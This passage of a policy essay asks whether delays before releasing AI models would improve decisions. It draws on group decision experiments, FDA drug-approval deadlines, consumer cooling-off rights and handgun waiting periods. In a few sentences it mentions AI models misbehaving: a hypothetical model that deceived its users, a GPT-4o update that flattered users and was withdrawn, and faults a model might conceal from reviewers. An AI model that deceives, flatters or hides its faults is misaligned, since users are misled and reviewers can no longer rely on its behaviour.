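### What people do with the time

Poor memory is one reason groups fail. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* reports an experiment that paid people according to the group's choice, so everyone had the same interest in getting it right. Most groups still chose the worse option, mainly because members misremembered what they had read. When someone misremembered a shared fact, the others usually corrected it. But if someone forgets a fact that only they have read, nobody else can supply it, however long the meeting lasts.

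People also seem to pay less attention to the facts once they know what the others want. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes experiments in which participants received all the information the other group members had. Those who first heard which candidates the others preferred were worse at finding the best one, and a memory test suggested that they had paid less attention to the facts. A longer meeting that opens with everyone stating a preference may therefore waste much of its extra time. *Is a Meeting Worth the Time* recommends that executives collect information privately from each member during the meeting, which brings out unshared facts and evidence against the favoured option.

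Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, distinguish the intensity of a discussion from its bias and argue that groups need to improve both. If the managers doubled the length of their meeting but spent all of it on Boyd's strengths, the discussion would be more intense but just as biased.

Getting groups to discuss more information has often failed to improve their decisions. Klocke (2007) tested two kinds of training, each aimed at a different bias in group discussion. Trained groups discussed more information and showed less bias towards their first preference, but their decisions were no better. Groups whose members disagreed at the start made better decisions when they had no training. *Process gains in group decision making* reports a version of the task in which faulty group discussion could not affect the result, and people still did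 not always find the best option. They apparently kept their first judgment even when they could see the evidence against it.

The largest recent experiment had a similar result. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues asked 281 online groups of five to choose a fictional city to host a sporting event. Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message asking them to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either an untrained person or GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The AI facilitator wrote to the group every 90 seconds, encouraged everyone to speak and kept a tally of pros and cons. With its help, the least active members participated more and the groups shared more information. Neither kind of facilitator significantly improved the final choice. Alsobay and colleagues conclude that even a substantial increase in sharing did not overcome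 the hidden profile. A more capable model might do better.

*Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion but also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Experiments with similar techniques suggest that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger.

A group's voting rule can affect how long it gathers information before deciding. In *Sequential Sampling by Individuals and Groups* (Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2025), participants paid for information until they were ready to choose. Groups that decided by majority were faster but less accurate than those that required unanimity, and unanimity gave better results overall once the cost of the information was included. Requiring everyone's agreement prolonged deliberation somewhat without a fixed waiting period,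 because a single doubter could keep the search going.

### Studies in which time made no difference

Several experiments have found no benefit from extra time. Bowman cites a 1981 study in which mock juries followed much the same process under different time limits, and a 2000 study in which product development teams under time pressure made products of similar quality to those of other teams. Bowman also cites research in which groups talked for longer when they sat rather than stood, or when they were told to value accuracy, but did not make better choices. Two experiments by communication researchers in 1997 varied both the information groups received and the time they had to consider it. More information led to better decisions, while time pressure had no effect on quality.

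These results fit Bowman's table better than they first appear to. The 1997 experiments suggest that good information matters more than extra discussion time, and extra time also made no difference to Bowman's groups when they had only their memories to work from. The jury study measured how groups moved towards agreement, but juries could reach good or bad verdicts in the same way. A product team's work involves far more than one decision, so the quality of that work is only weak evidence about deliberation.

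Other studies compare how long groups chose to talk with how well they did. Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024), in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, gave 44 groups up to 15 minutes to select a university lecturer from three candidates. Groups that chose correctly talked for a median of 9.3 minutes and the others for 8.2. The difference could easily be chance, and the statistical test was too weak to show whether discussion length was related to success. How closely members' heart rates rose and fell together predicted success better than discussion length did, perhaps because it reflected how attentive they were to one another. *Enhancing physiology learning through group dynamics*, published in 2025, describes 24 groups of medical students who took between 9 and almost 38 minutes to choose survival equipment. Groups that took longer did not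 choose significantly better.

These comparisons can't show what an extra ten minutes would do for a particular group. A group may talk longer because it is thorough, confused or stuck in an argument. If confused groups tend to talk longest, discussion length could appear useless even if every group benefited from the time. Bowman's thesis avoids that problem by assigning incentives at random, so it deserves more weight on this question than its age and small groups would suggest.

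Evidence from workplaces suggests that a middle level of pressure works best. Maruping, Venkatesh and colleagues (2015), in *Folding Under Pressure or Rising to the Occasion*, studied 111 project teams. Where leaders did little to plan and pace the work, mild time pressure was associated with better performance, but moderate or heavy pressure with worse. Where leaders managed time well, more pressure was mostly associated with better performance. This was a field study of how much pressure people felt, so badly run teams may simply have felt more of it. *Fast and high quality decision making* argues that teams whose members work closely together can decide both faster and better, which would mean that a slow decision is sometimes a sign of a poor team.

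Hurry may also affect who speaks. *Gender diversity and team performance under time pressure* (Kearney, Razinskas and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 142 teams of four. Teams with a greater mix of men and women did better than more uniform teams when members felt little time pressure, and worse when they felt a lot. Under pressure, people in the mixed teams were more likely to go quiet and stop contributing. If the same happens on a review board, the group loses any information that only the silent members have, and the others may take their silence for agreement, as Kennedy's advisers did before the Bay of Pigs.

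### Diminishing returns

*Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity* (Moore and Tenney, 2012) reviews research on deadlines in groups and concludes that time pressure generally harms the quality of work. People with little time explore less and rely more on habits and rules of thumb. But each additional hour improves the result by less than the hour before, so giving a group more time can improve its work while making it less productive.

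A little algebra shows what this implies for the length of a delay. Let q(t) be the probability of a correct decision after t days of discussion, V the value of deciding correctly and not wrongly, and c the cost of each day of waiting. A further day is worth having as long as

V × q′(t) > c,

where q′(t) is the increase in probability that the day brings. If the tenth day raises the probability by one percentage point and the decision is worth $1 billion, that day is worth $10 million. For a decision worth $10,000 it is worth $100, and the group should probably have stopped already. Diminishing returns therefore justify short meetings about small matters and are compatible with long delays before very consequential ones.

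Nobody has measured q(t) for decisions to release AI models. Bowman compared only two lengths of discussion, which is too few to show the shape of the curve. The shape also depends on the task. In a hidden profile the number of facts is fixed, so further discussion adds little once people have shared every fact and had time to think it over. New test results would add to the facts, so the curve could keep rising for as long as testing continued.

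### From student groups to expert boards

Most of these participants were students who had never met and had at most a small prize at stake, but experience alone does not seem to solve the problem. Coffeng and colleagues gave a hidden profile to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, who worked in groups of three to choose a manager from three candidates. Eight other board members read the complete profiles, and all of them picked the best candidate. With the facts divided among their members, only 8 of the 42 groups that reached a decision (19 per cent) picked that candidate, almost the same rate as the students in 1985.

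When at least two of a group's three members agreed beforehand, the group adopted their choice in 29 of 35 cases. Longer discussion did not predict a better choice, and groups that finished sooner were more confident and more satisfied. Some groups had to follow a procedure, either arguing for a candidate drawn at random or filling in a sheet of pros and cons. These groups talked for longer and believed they had weighed the arguments better, but only 3 of 21 chose correctly, compared with 5 of 21 groups without a procedure. That difference could easily be due to chance. These results suggest that a review board's satisfaction with a delay would be poor evidence that the delay had worked.

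These were experienced people, but they were not working as a board. They met that day and decided about a fictional vacancy, with ten minutes to read and fifteen to talk without their papers. Directors with several weeks can reread a report, call the person who wrote it and adjourn if something seems wrong. Having the facts in writing seems to have made extra time useful in Bowman's experiment, so Coffeng's result probably understates what a real board could gain from a delay.

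The experiments are also likely to exaggerate the gain because researchers design hidden profiles so that nearly everyone starts out wrong. Members of a real board may usually start out right, in which case more discussion would improve few decisions. Kelly and Karau found that hurried groups did better when people already leaned towards the correct drug. A release decision would resemble a hidden profile if all the directors had seen the same impressive test scores while one engineer knew that the model had deceived its users and another knew of an unrepaired security flaw. No one knows how common such cases are inside AI companies.

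A laboratory task also has a correct answer, which the experimenter usually defines by counting every fact equally. A board deciding whether to release a model has to weigh likely benefits against harms that may be rare but very severe, and a single fact can reasonably outweigh twenty others. Its members could share everything they know, think about it for a month and still disagree, because extra time can reveal this kind of disagreement but can't settle it.

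The experiments cannot help in choosing between a 30-day and a 60-day delay, because extrapolating from a difference of eight minutes to one of 30 days would be guesswork. They are more useful for deciding how to use the time available. Each reviewer could write down their findings, mark the facts the others have not seen, and circulate the document before anyone states a preference. This would take a day or two and would address two of the failures researchers have found most often: groups overlook facts that only one member knows, and they agree too early. It would not guarantee a good decision, since even unhurried groups whose members had these facts underlined for them chose the wrong drug in 4 cases out of 14.

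## Drug approvals made close to a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines, and since 1992 its reviewers have worked to fixed deadlines. They are experts with months to study each file, so they resemble a future AI regulator more closely than Bowman's timed students do. Some of their mistakes also become public years later, when the agency adds a warning to a drug or the company has to withdraw it.

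### The review clock

For two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Critics complained more about how long it took to approve drugs than about which drugs it rejected. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 as a bargain in which drug companies would pay fees so that the FDA could hire more staff, and the FDA would review their applications faster.

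The review period starts when a company submits its application. The agency has six months to review a priority drug, meaning one that has no satisfactory alternative or improves significantly on existing treatments. The limit for any other new drug was originally 12 months and fell to 10 after 1997. The agency aims to finish 90% of reviews within these limits, and there is no minimum review time.

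KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* points out that no law obliges the agency to meet the deadline. A late drug stays off the market until the agency approves it. If the agency misses its targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees that pay for staff. But once a review is late, it can no longer count towards the annual target, so the agency has much less reason to hurry it.

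Carpenter and colleagues argue that this arrangement favours speed over care. A late review is obvious immediately, while the damage from a careless approval is uncertain and may take years to appear. A reviewer with doubts can still meet the deadline by rejecting the application, which sends the work back to the company.

### Approvals bunch before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn first reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that approvals clustered just before the deadlines. The 2012 paper examined the pattern in 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. It estimated the hazard of approval for each month, which is the chance that the agency approves a drug that month if it has not already done so. The table gives the hazard relative to a common baseline.

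| Type of drug and deadline | Two months before | Deadline month | Two months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority, 6 months | 2.1 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard, 12 months (1993–1997) | 0.4 | 11.7 | 1.5 |
| Standard, 10 months (since 1997) | 0 | 7.8 | 3.8 |

The peak for standard drugs moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the deadline did, and drugs submitted before 1993 show no such peak. This pattern would be hard to explain without the deadline. The drop after the deadline is less clear than it looks in the table. The hazard for priority drugs was still 11.1 in the seventh month and 9.7 in the ninth, and the fall after the 10-month deadline was not statistically significant.

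### The dispute over safety

The 2008 study also compared drugs approved in the two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at any other time. It originally reported that the drugs approved near the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons, 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new black-box warning (the most serious kind on a drug's label), and 3.3 times the odds that the manufacturer would stop selling at least one dosage form. Three agency officials, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, challenged the study in the same journal, and its authors published a correction.

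The 2012 paper examined 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007 and again found the two most serious results. Drugs approved near the deadline had 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal and 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning. Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure is very imprecise, and its standard error implies a range of about 1.5 to 32. Drugs approved near the deadline also drew about 70 per cent more safety alerts. For discontinued dosage forms, the odds ratio fell to 1.5 in the full sample and was no longer significant. Discontinuation is the weakest of these measures of safety, because companies often drop products that sell badly.

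Two of the three officials then challenged the new paper too. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that the new paper contained several clear data errors and left out obvious confounders, which are other differences between the drugs that could explain the result. When they corrected the data and added plausible confounders, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. The officials had an interest in defending their agency's record, as Carpenter did in defending his earlier finding.

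*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), a separate study of 222 drugs and biological products approved from 2001 to 2010, partly supports Carpenter. Products approved near the deadline later had safety events at 1.9 times the rate of others (confidence interval 1.2 to 3.1). But products that the agency reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest, which suggests that a short review is not dangerous in itself.

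The most likely reason for the link between deadlines and later harm is that easy cases finish early. A drug with clean trial results may get through in five months, while one with worrying signs of a liver problem takes all the available time and would probably cause more problems later whatever the deadline. The link would then appear even if the deadline made nobody careless. Reviewers might also do worse work when a date forces them to stop with questions still open, and the study's figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

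Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, doubt that reviewers could have caught most of these problems. Drugs that had priority review or a boxed warning at approval were more likely to have serious safety problems later, but few other easily quantified features of the review predicted these problems. If they are right, another month of review would have achieved little without a new trial.

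Besides deciding whether to approve a drug, reviewers also settle its dose, its warnings and which patients should not take it. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage from rushing occurs in these decisions. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, agency staff said they had too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors were concerned that staff rushed to finish the labels at the end. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee of outside experts than drugs reviewed without deadlines. Drugs approved right before the deadline may have been especially likely to miss that step, but only one of two statistical models found a significant difference.

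It is well established that drug approvals bunch close to deadlines. It is plausible that drugs approved then have more safety problems, and two research teams have found this in overlapping sets of drugs, but nobody has shown how much of the difference the deadline caused.

### Deadlines that nobody imposed

Reviewers also seem to hurry when no formal deadline requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers more than 8,000 drug approvals in the United States, Europe, China, Japan and South Korea. Almost 19 per cent came in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries. The FDA's reporting year ends in September, so a formal annual quota would have produced a surge then. Cohen,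 Gurun and Li think reviewers want to finish pending work before a break.

Drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reported adverse effects in both the United States and the European Union, although the American estimate is only borderline significant with full controls. The number of reports rose further in years when a larger share of approvals fell in December. December drugs were no more novel than others, and the American result remained after controlling for disease and market size.

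Companies might also have timed their riskiest applications to reach a busy reviewer. To test this, Cohen and colleagues calculated when each American drug would have received its decision if its review had finished exactly on time. Drugs due in December were no more harmful than others, which counts against such timing. This result also raises a doubt about their own explanation, because drugs due in December were presumably more likely than most to be decided that month. If reviewers were careless then, some of the extra harm should have appeared in this group too.

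According to the study, hurried reviewers favor approval because politicians and the press count approvals, while nobody sees the injuries that a rejection prevented. A rejected company also complains immediately, but the future victims of a bad drug can't, because they don't yet know who they are.

### What faster approval is worth

The deadlines also sped up reviews, as Congress intended. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News. For someone with a fatal illness and no other treatment, getting a drug 14 months sooner could easily matter more than a higher risk of side effects.

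The economists Philipson and Sun estimated that faster reviews were worth $18 billion to $31 billion to patients and drug companies combined. They estimated the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, so the lowest benefit still exceeds the highest cost by $1.4 billion.

That conclusion depends heavily on how many people the withdrawn drugs harmed. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) relied on reports that doctors, patients and companies sent to the agency voluntarily. Those reports implied 1,349 deaths from Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because it caused heart attacks. A 2005 study led by David Graham compared patients' medical records instead and estimated 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks, 44 per cent of them fatal, or at least 38,000 deaths. An FDA official dismissed those deaths as the product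 of a mathematical model. If Graham's estimate is even roughly right, the harm from Vioxx alone could cancel the whole gain from faster reviews.

It would be unfair to blame the deadline for all those deaths, though, because a slower review might have approved Vioxx too. The deadline also doesn't account for all the time saved, because the fees paid for more reviewers. The staff of the agency's drug centre more than doubled between 1981 and 2005, and Congress could have sped up reviews somewhat by funding more staff without setting a deadline. But in April 2025 the agency cut about 3,500 jobs, and *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity* warns that this may make reviews take longer. If the deadlines don't change, fewer people will have to do the same work in the same time.

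Cohen and colleagues roughly estimated that rushed December reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. They could not measure how many patients the same drugs helped. They added that if regulators are generally too cautious, a hasty review might do more good than harm. But an agency that wanted to be less cautious should lower its standard all year, since there is no reason to lower it only in December.

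### A latest date and an earliest date

A 30-day review rule can push reviewers in opposite directions, depending on whether 30 days is the maximum or the minimum. Suppose a reviewer finds a strange test result on day 25 and needs ten more days to check it. If 30 days is the maximum, the check would miss the deadline, so the reviewer has a reason to accept the first reassuring explanation. If it is the minimum, the first five days of checking delay nobody, because the product can't go out before day 30 anyway, and the reviewer can take the other five without breaking the rule.

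In the earlier algebra, a minimum review time removes most of the penalty for each extra day of checking until the earliest decision date. A maximum review time adds a large penalty at the end, when the reviewer may have just found something worth investigating. The drug studies suggest that rushing reviewers to meet a maximum can be harmful, but they don't show that forcing reviewers to wait would help, because none of the drugs had to spend a minimum period under review.

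Cohen and colleagues propose something like a minimum wait for drugs approved just before the end of a month, the end of the year or a long holiday. These drugs would go into a "holding tank", and reviewers would look at them again before the company could sell them. A drug approved on 23 December might get its second look in early January. This would delay only the approvals most likely to have been rushed, and it specifies what reviewers would do during the wait. Nobody has tested the proposal, and reviewers who know that a second check is coming might take less care over the first.

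A minimum delay doesn't guarantee that reviewers start early. A reviewer could leave the file unopened until day 28, and the December figures suggest that people readily treat a convenient date as a deadline. If the developer, the press and the reviewer's superiors all expect an answer on day 30, the earliest decision date will work much like a deadline. A law that set the earliest and latest dates on the same day would guarantee time for review but also create a rush. A later final date would leave time to follow up a late finding, particularly if a serious new result could extend it.

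The rule for missed deadlines matters here too. A drug company has good reason to answer the FDA's questions quickly, because it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. Some proposals for AI models would allow release whenever the reviewer ran late, so a developer could gain by answering slowly.

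## Consumer law: the right to cancel a purchase

The law gives buyers a few days to cancel certain kinds of purchase after the deal has taken effect. Nobody reviews the deal in the meantime, and it stands if the buyer does nothing. Millions of people have this right, so there is fairly good evidence on how often people reconsider a decision they have already made.

### How the rules work

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair trade practices, gives people who buy from a door-to-door seller three business days after the sale to cancel for any reason. The FTC's *16 CFR Part 429* defines such a sale broadly. The seller must solicit it in person, and the buyer must agree to it away from the seller's place of business, such as at the buyer's home or in a hall rented for the day. The rule applies even if the buyer invited the seller. The seller must provide written notice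 of the right to cancel. A buyer who cancels gets the money back and returns whatever the seller has delivered.

The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 similarly lets people cancel a loan secured by their main home. It exempts mortgages for buying or building the home (Sovern 2014, *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*). It covers many home improvements, because state law often gives the contractor a claim on the house automatically. The borrower can cancel until midnight on the third business day after signing or after receiving the lender's disclosures, whichever is later, so the three days don't begin if the lender leaves out the disclosures. If the borrower cancels, the lender loses its claim on the house and refunds any payments, and the borrower returns any property received or pays its reasonable value.

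The House of Representatives had voted to require lenders to make the disclosures at least three days before the deal, which would have been closer to a waiting period. The committee that merged the House and Senate bills replaced this with a right to withdraw and gave no reason.

The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from distance contracts, such as online and telephone purchases, and from most contracts made away from the seller's premises. The period starts on delivery for goods and when the parties make the contract for services. If the seller doesn't tell the buyer about the right, the period lasts 12 months longer. If the seller supplies the information during those 12 months, the period ends 14 days later.

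Since 19 June 2026, online traders must also provide a clearly labelled withdrawal button on the website or app they sell through. De Smedt's *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts* describes a two-step process meant to make leaving a contract as easy as entering it. Previously, buyers often had to search for forms, draft emails or go through customer support, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update*.

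### Hard selling and unseen goods

American lawmakers first adopted these rights to protect people from salesmen who came to their homes. In 1968 Maryland's attorney general showed Congress a script for selling a camera. In the script, the salesman quotes a price of $9.97 a year and asks whether that would fit the family budget. He then says that other customers disliked dragging out such a small bill, and asks for $9.97 a month for 15 months instead. A customer who had agreed to the yearly price was now being asked to pay about $150 in total.

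Supporters of the right to cancel a doorstep sale expect the pressure on the buyer to wear off once the salesperson leaves. Eidenmüller's *Why Withdrawal Rights?* argues that the right must be compulsory in these sales, because the pressure that distorts the decision to buy would also distort a decision to give up the right.

An online shopper feels less pressure but can't try on shoes before buying them. Economists call something an experience good if the buyer can judge it only by using it. Eidenmüller gives the example of a restaurant meal and points out that clothes can become experience goods too when sold at a distance. A withdrawal right lets the buyer open the parcel before deciding whether to keep the goods. It does little for services such as legal advice, because most clients can't tell good advice from bad even after receiving it.

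Eidenmüller would let buyers in distance sales choose between a contract with a withdrawal right and a slightly cheaper one without it, a choice they don't have under EU law.

### Who bears the cost

Ben-Shahar and Posner (2011), in *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law*, treat the right to cancel as a trade-off. The buyer learns about the goods by keeping them for a while, but the goods lose value in the meantime and the seller bears the loss. They find a plausible economic case for the right, at least as a default rule that applies unless the parties agree otherwise.

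Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, propose judging paternalistic laws by whether they greatly help people who make mistakes while doing little harm to those who don't. A withdrawal right seems likely to pass this test, because satisfied buyers can ignore it. Eidenmüller objects that satisfied buyers do pay for the right, since sellers in a competitive market pass the cost of cancellations on to all buyers. Some buyers also abuse the right. German retailers told researchers about customers who "borrowed" wedding dresses for a single event.

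Suppose 2 in 100 buyers cancel a contract for new windows, and each cancellation costs the seller $150. The seller must add $3 to every bill. If cancelling saves each of those two buyers $400 on average, the benefit spread over all the buyers is $8, leaving a net gain of $5 per sale. In general, the right is worth having if

r × (b − k) > c,

where r is the share of buyers who cancel, b the average benefit to a buyer who cancels, k the cost of a cancellation to the seller, and c any cost that arises on every sale, such as printing notices or making customers wait. When r is very small, the right does little good, and even a small c can outweigh it.

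The direct cost to sellers seems to be small. In Sovern's survey of American businesses, 83 per cent of those that answered the question said the right to cancel had cost them nothing or very little. When the FTC asked for comments on its rule in 2009, the only merchant to object sold fresh fish, which would be worthless by the time he could reclaim it.

A right to cancel can delay a purchase much as a waiting period would, because many sellers don't deliver until the cancellation period has ended.

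### How rarely buyers cancel

In 2010 Sovern's research assistants telephoned 1,875 businesses, mostly home improvement contractors. Two hundred agreed to answer questions, and 155 of those said they gave customers a written notice of the right to cancel. Of these 155, 35 per cent said buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29 per cent put the rate below 1 per cent. Only 3 per cent reported that a tenth or more of their buyers cancelled.

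Two surveys for the FTC in 1981 found few cancellations. In one, of more than 1,400 consumers, none of those who had bought something covered by the rule had used it to cancel. In the other, executives of direct-selling companies estimated that customers cancelled 0.3 per cent of contracts within three days, including cancellations that didn't rely on the rule.

European buyers cancel more often, especially when they shop at a distance. Eidenmüller cites studies in which buyers cancelled 2 to 5 per cent of doorstep sales and 15 to 35 per cent of distance sales. In Germany, the cancellation rate for distance sales rose from 24 per cent in 1998 to 35 per cent in 2004. These figures predate most of today's online shopping.

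The gap between doorstep and distance sales suggests that new information changes more minds than a few days to reflect. An online shopper can try on a pair of shoes and find that they pinch, while someone who has signed a contract for new windows usually learns nothing more about them in three days. In one of the 1981 surveys, about 82 per cent of buyers said their goods arrived only after the three days had passed. The EU's choice to start the cancellation period on delivery may therefore matter more than the period's greater length.

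But Eidenmüller suspects that many online shoppers order things to try them out. Someone who buys two sizes and returns one as planned has not changed their mind, so the figures for distance sales overstate how often people do, which makes the comparison less reliable.

### Why they keep what they bought

Some buyers keep their purchase because they are happy with it. In the 1981 consumer survey, 78 per cent said they were very satisfied, and only seven people had been dissatisfied before the goods arrived. If this is why few buyers cancel, low use of the right to cancel doesn't mean the law has failed.

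Other buyers keep things they would not choose again. Sovern describes an experiment in which researchers gave some people a coffee mug and others a candy bar, then offered each person a swap. About nine in ten people in each group kept what they had, although nobody had chosen it. This is the endowment effect, people's tendency to value things more once they own them. It may begin before the goods arrive, because in another experiment people began to prefer a restaurant as soon as they received a coupon for it.

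People also tend to defend a choice after making it. Participants in a study of racetrack betting rated a horse more highly once they had predicted it would win. A buyer who thinks this way may spend the three days looking for reasons to be pleased with the windows. In the Consumer Action Law Centre's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, an Australian researcher recalls that families who had signed large contracts for poor educational software were very unlikely to cancel within ten days.

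Inertia adds to these effects, because cancelling takes effort and the contract stands if the buyer does nothing. Of the roughly two dozen dissatisfied buyers in the 1981 survey who took no action, about a quarter said they had not wanted to offend the salesperson.

Many people probably never learn that they can cancel. In Sovern's survey, 53 per cent of sellers who gave only a written notice said buyers never cancelled, compared with 27 per cent of those who also mentioned the right aloud. One seller kept quiet because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". Sellers chose whether to mention the right, so those who did may also have made cancelling easier in other ways. Even among sellers who mentioned it, only 14 per cent reported that at least one buyer in twenty cancelled.

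If attachment and ignorance are the main obstacles, a longer period won't help much. Eidenmüller considers reversing the default, so that the contract lapses unless the buyer confirms it by the end of the period. He rejects the idea because most buyers would confirm, which would make the paperwork wasteful, and because some would use the goods for free and then let the contract lapse. But reversing the default would directly address inertia, because a buyer who did nothing would not be bound by the contract.

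### Could an unused right still deter bad selling?

The right to cancel might make sellers behave better, so that few buyers need to use it. Sovern said in Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024) that low use could mean businesses were offering better deals or that the right was doing no good.

Some old evidence supports deterrence. When the FTC was considering its rule, officials from several states with cancellation laws reported that complaints about door-to-door sales had fallen sharply. But Michigan also had such a law, and its consumer council still received 68 complaints about these sales in a year. Only seven of the 68 customers had asked the seller to cancel within three business days.

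One of the 1981 surveys found that 77 per cent of telephone shoppers were very satisfied in states with a right to cancel telephone purchases, compared with 70 per cent in states without one. The samples were small. Shoppers in the states without the right were also slightly more likely to believe they had it, so it is hard to attribute the difference in satisfaction to the law.

Sovern doubts that the right to cancel deters dishonest sellers, since their buyers almost never cancel. His survey can't settle the question, because few businesses were willing to answer and those that did were probably more honest than the rest. Still, the right can deter sellers only if they expect a bad deal to be cancelled, and they have little reason to expect that when buyers don't know their rights or have already talked themselves into liking the purchase.

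The right may even help sellers close a sale. The New Daily's *Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us* (2016) reports a Deakin University study in which test subjects almost never cancelled. The study also found that telemarketers and door-to-door sellers used the cooling-off period to push people into unnecessary purchases. In Sovern's survey, 31 per cent of sellers thought the right made buyers more willing to buy. A customer who expects to reconsider later has less reason to think carefully now, and will probably never reconsider.

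### Withdrawing an AI model

A hosted AI model, which customers use on the developer's servers, comes closest to a purchase that the buyer can return. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users, and withdrew it days later after users complained. OpenAI needed no legal right to do this, because a developer can already switch off a hosted model whenever it likes. A law that only allowed developers to reconsider would therefore change nothing for these models.

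A law could instead require the developer to decide again. Approval for the release might lapse after 30 days unless the company's board renewed it in writing after reviewing the first month's findings. Eidenmüller's objection about paperwork is much weaker here, because a developer makes a handful of major releases a year while a shop makes thousands of sales. The renewal could still become a formality. Executives who have publicly announced and praised a model have at least as much reason to defend their choice as someone who bet on a horse, so the second decision should probably be made by people who did not approve the launch. However, the experiments on attachment tested individuals, and companies may behave differently.

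The usual justifications for a withdrawal right, sales pressure and lack of information, don't fit a developer well. Eidenmüller would not extend the protection against hard selling to businesses, because he considers them better informed and more used to sales pressure than consumers. A developer also knows more about its own model than any outsider does. It may still learn a lot from the first weeks of public use, as a shopper does by trying on shoes. With millions of users, a common fault such as flattery will show up quickly. A rare fault, or one that the model conceals, may stay hidden for a long time, as bad legal advice can, and the decision whether to withdraw the model would then rest on the same evidence as the decision to release it.

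Making a model easy to withdraw might also make boards more careless about launching it. Directors who have doubts about a model could approve it because they can always withdraw it, then find a month later that thousands of businesses depend on it. No one has measured this effect for AI releases, but the sales tactics in the Deakin study are a reason to take it seriously. A board could guard against it by approving a release only if it would still approve it without the option to withdraw.

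Published weights are more like fresh fish, because the developer can't get the copies back. A required second decision after release could at most stop the developer from publishing the next version.

Harm to outsiders is a problem even when the developer can switch the model off. A cancelled sale mostly affects the buyer and the seller, and the law can return each of them to roughly where they started. If a criminal uses a new model to empty a pensioner's bank account, withdrawing the model doesn't return the money. The pensioner had no part in the release and has no right to cancel it. A developer would lose revenue by withdrawing a model, while much of the benefit would go to other people, so it would probably withdraw too few models even if it reconsidered every release carefully.

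## Waiting periods for buying a handgun

Waiting-period laws give handgun buyers time to reconsider by making the dealer keep the gun for some days after the buyer has chosen it and often paid for it. The delay comes before the buyer receives the gun because a gunshot can't be undone. Many of these laws require nobody to do anything during the wait, which makes them the closest thing to a pure delay that researchers have been able to compare with data on deaths.

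### How the wait works

A waiting period is the time a buyer must wait between starting to buy a gun and collecting it. In January 2024, six states and Washington, D.C., had a waiting period for all gun purchases, and four more had one for certain types such as handguns, according to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*. The waits ranged from 3 to 14 days. Some other states require a permit, which has a similar effect because getting one takes time.

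Federal law sets a separate time limit for background checks. A licensed dealer sends the buyer's application to the FBI, which usually answers within minutes. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* explains that the sale goes ahead by default if the check is unfinished after three business days. This deadline favours the buyer, whereas a state waiting period sets a minimum delay even for buyers who pass the check at once.

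Supporters expect a waiting period to give an angry or suicidal impulse time to pass and officials more time to investigate the buyer. *Age and Suicide Impulsivity* (Donohue, Cai and Ravi, 2023) points out that intense suicidal thinking typically lasts only a few hours, so a delay could plausibly outlast it. Someone who gets through such a crisis has a good chance of living. Only about one in ten people who survive a suicide attempt later die by suicide, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham.

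### Fewer gun deaths in states with a wait

*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compares gun deaths by state and year from 1970 to 2014. Forty-four states, counting Washington, D.C., had a waiting period at some point in those years, and they adopted and repealed them at different times. The paper uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in deaths in states that adopt a waiting period with the change over the same years in other states. If gun homicides fall by 20 per cent in the first group and by 5 per cent in the second, the estimated effect of the waiting period is a reduction of roughly 15 percentage points.

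Their model was

ln(r) = α + λ + βW + γB + δX + ε,

where r is the death rate in one state and year. W is 1 if the state has a waiting period and 0 if it doesn't, and B does the same for background checks. The term α absorbs lasting differences between states, λ absorbs changes that affect the whole country in a given year, and X covers conditions such as poverty, income and alcohol consumption. The last term, ε, is whatever the model leaves unexplained. For gun homicides β came out at −0.186, which means about 17 per cent fewer deaths.

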